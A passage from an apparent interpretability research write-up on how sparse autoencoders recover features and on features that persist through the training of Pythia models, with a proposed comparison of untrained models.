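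Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mostly the most frequent ones. The quantization model predicts that larger models add rarer skills, so SAEs may be worst at finding the features that Pythia-1.4B has and Pythia-14M lacks.

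### Structure that training builds on

A feature that exists before training may still matter afterward. *Features have life history. And we should care* followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and identified about 50 in each model that persisted through most of training. About 35% of these in the 160M model and 31% in the 410M model were already weakly active at step 0. Yet removing all the persistent features from the fully trained models raised the loss by 0.90 nats at 160M and 0.52 nats at 410M. Removing about as many narrow features had almost no effect at 160M and raised the loss by 0.24 nats at 410M.

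The initial network can therefore partly determine when a feature fires, while the feature's effect on predictions develops later. In the same experiment, resetting the persistent features' decoder directions to those from step 1,000 did about as much harm as removing the features. This is good evidence that the directions changed during training, but the features' roles may have stayed the same, because the rest of the model had changed too.

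Testing persistence across sizes still needs a comparison between two untrained models. Untrained versions of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have the same tokenizer, so their SAEs could both contain features for "papers" and "trainers" that fire on the same tokens. If these models matched on 25% of their features in the invented example above, training would account for at most 5 points of the 30% match between the trained models. The comparison would be most useful if it reported single-token features separately from features that respond to many tokens, because untrained models should be least likely to match on the latter.
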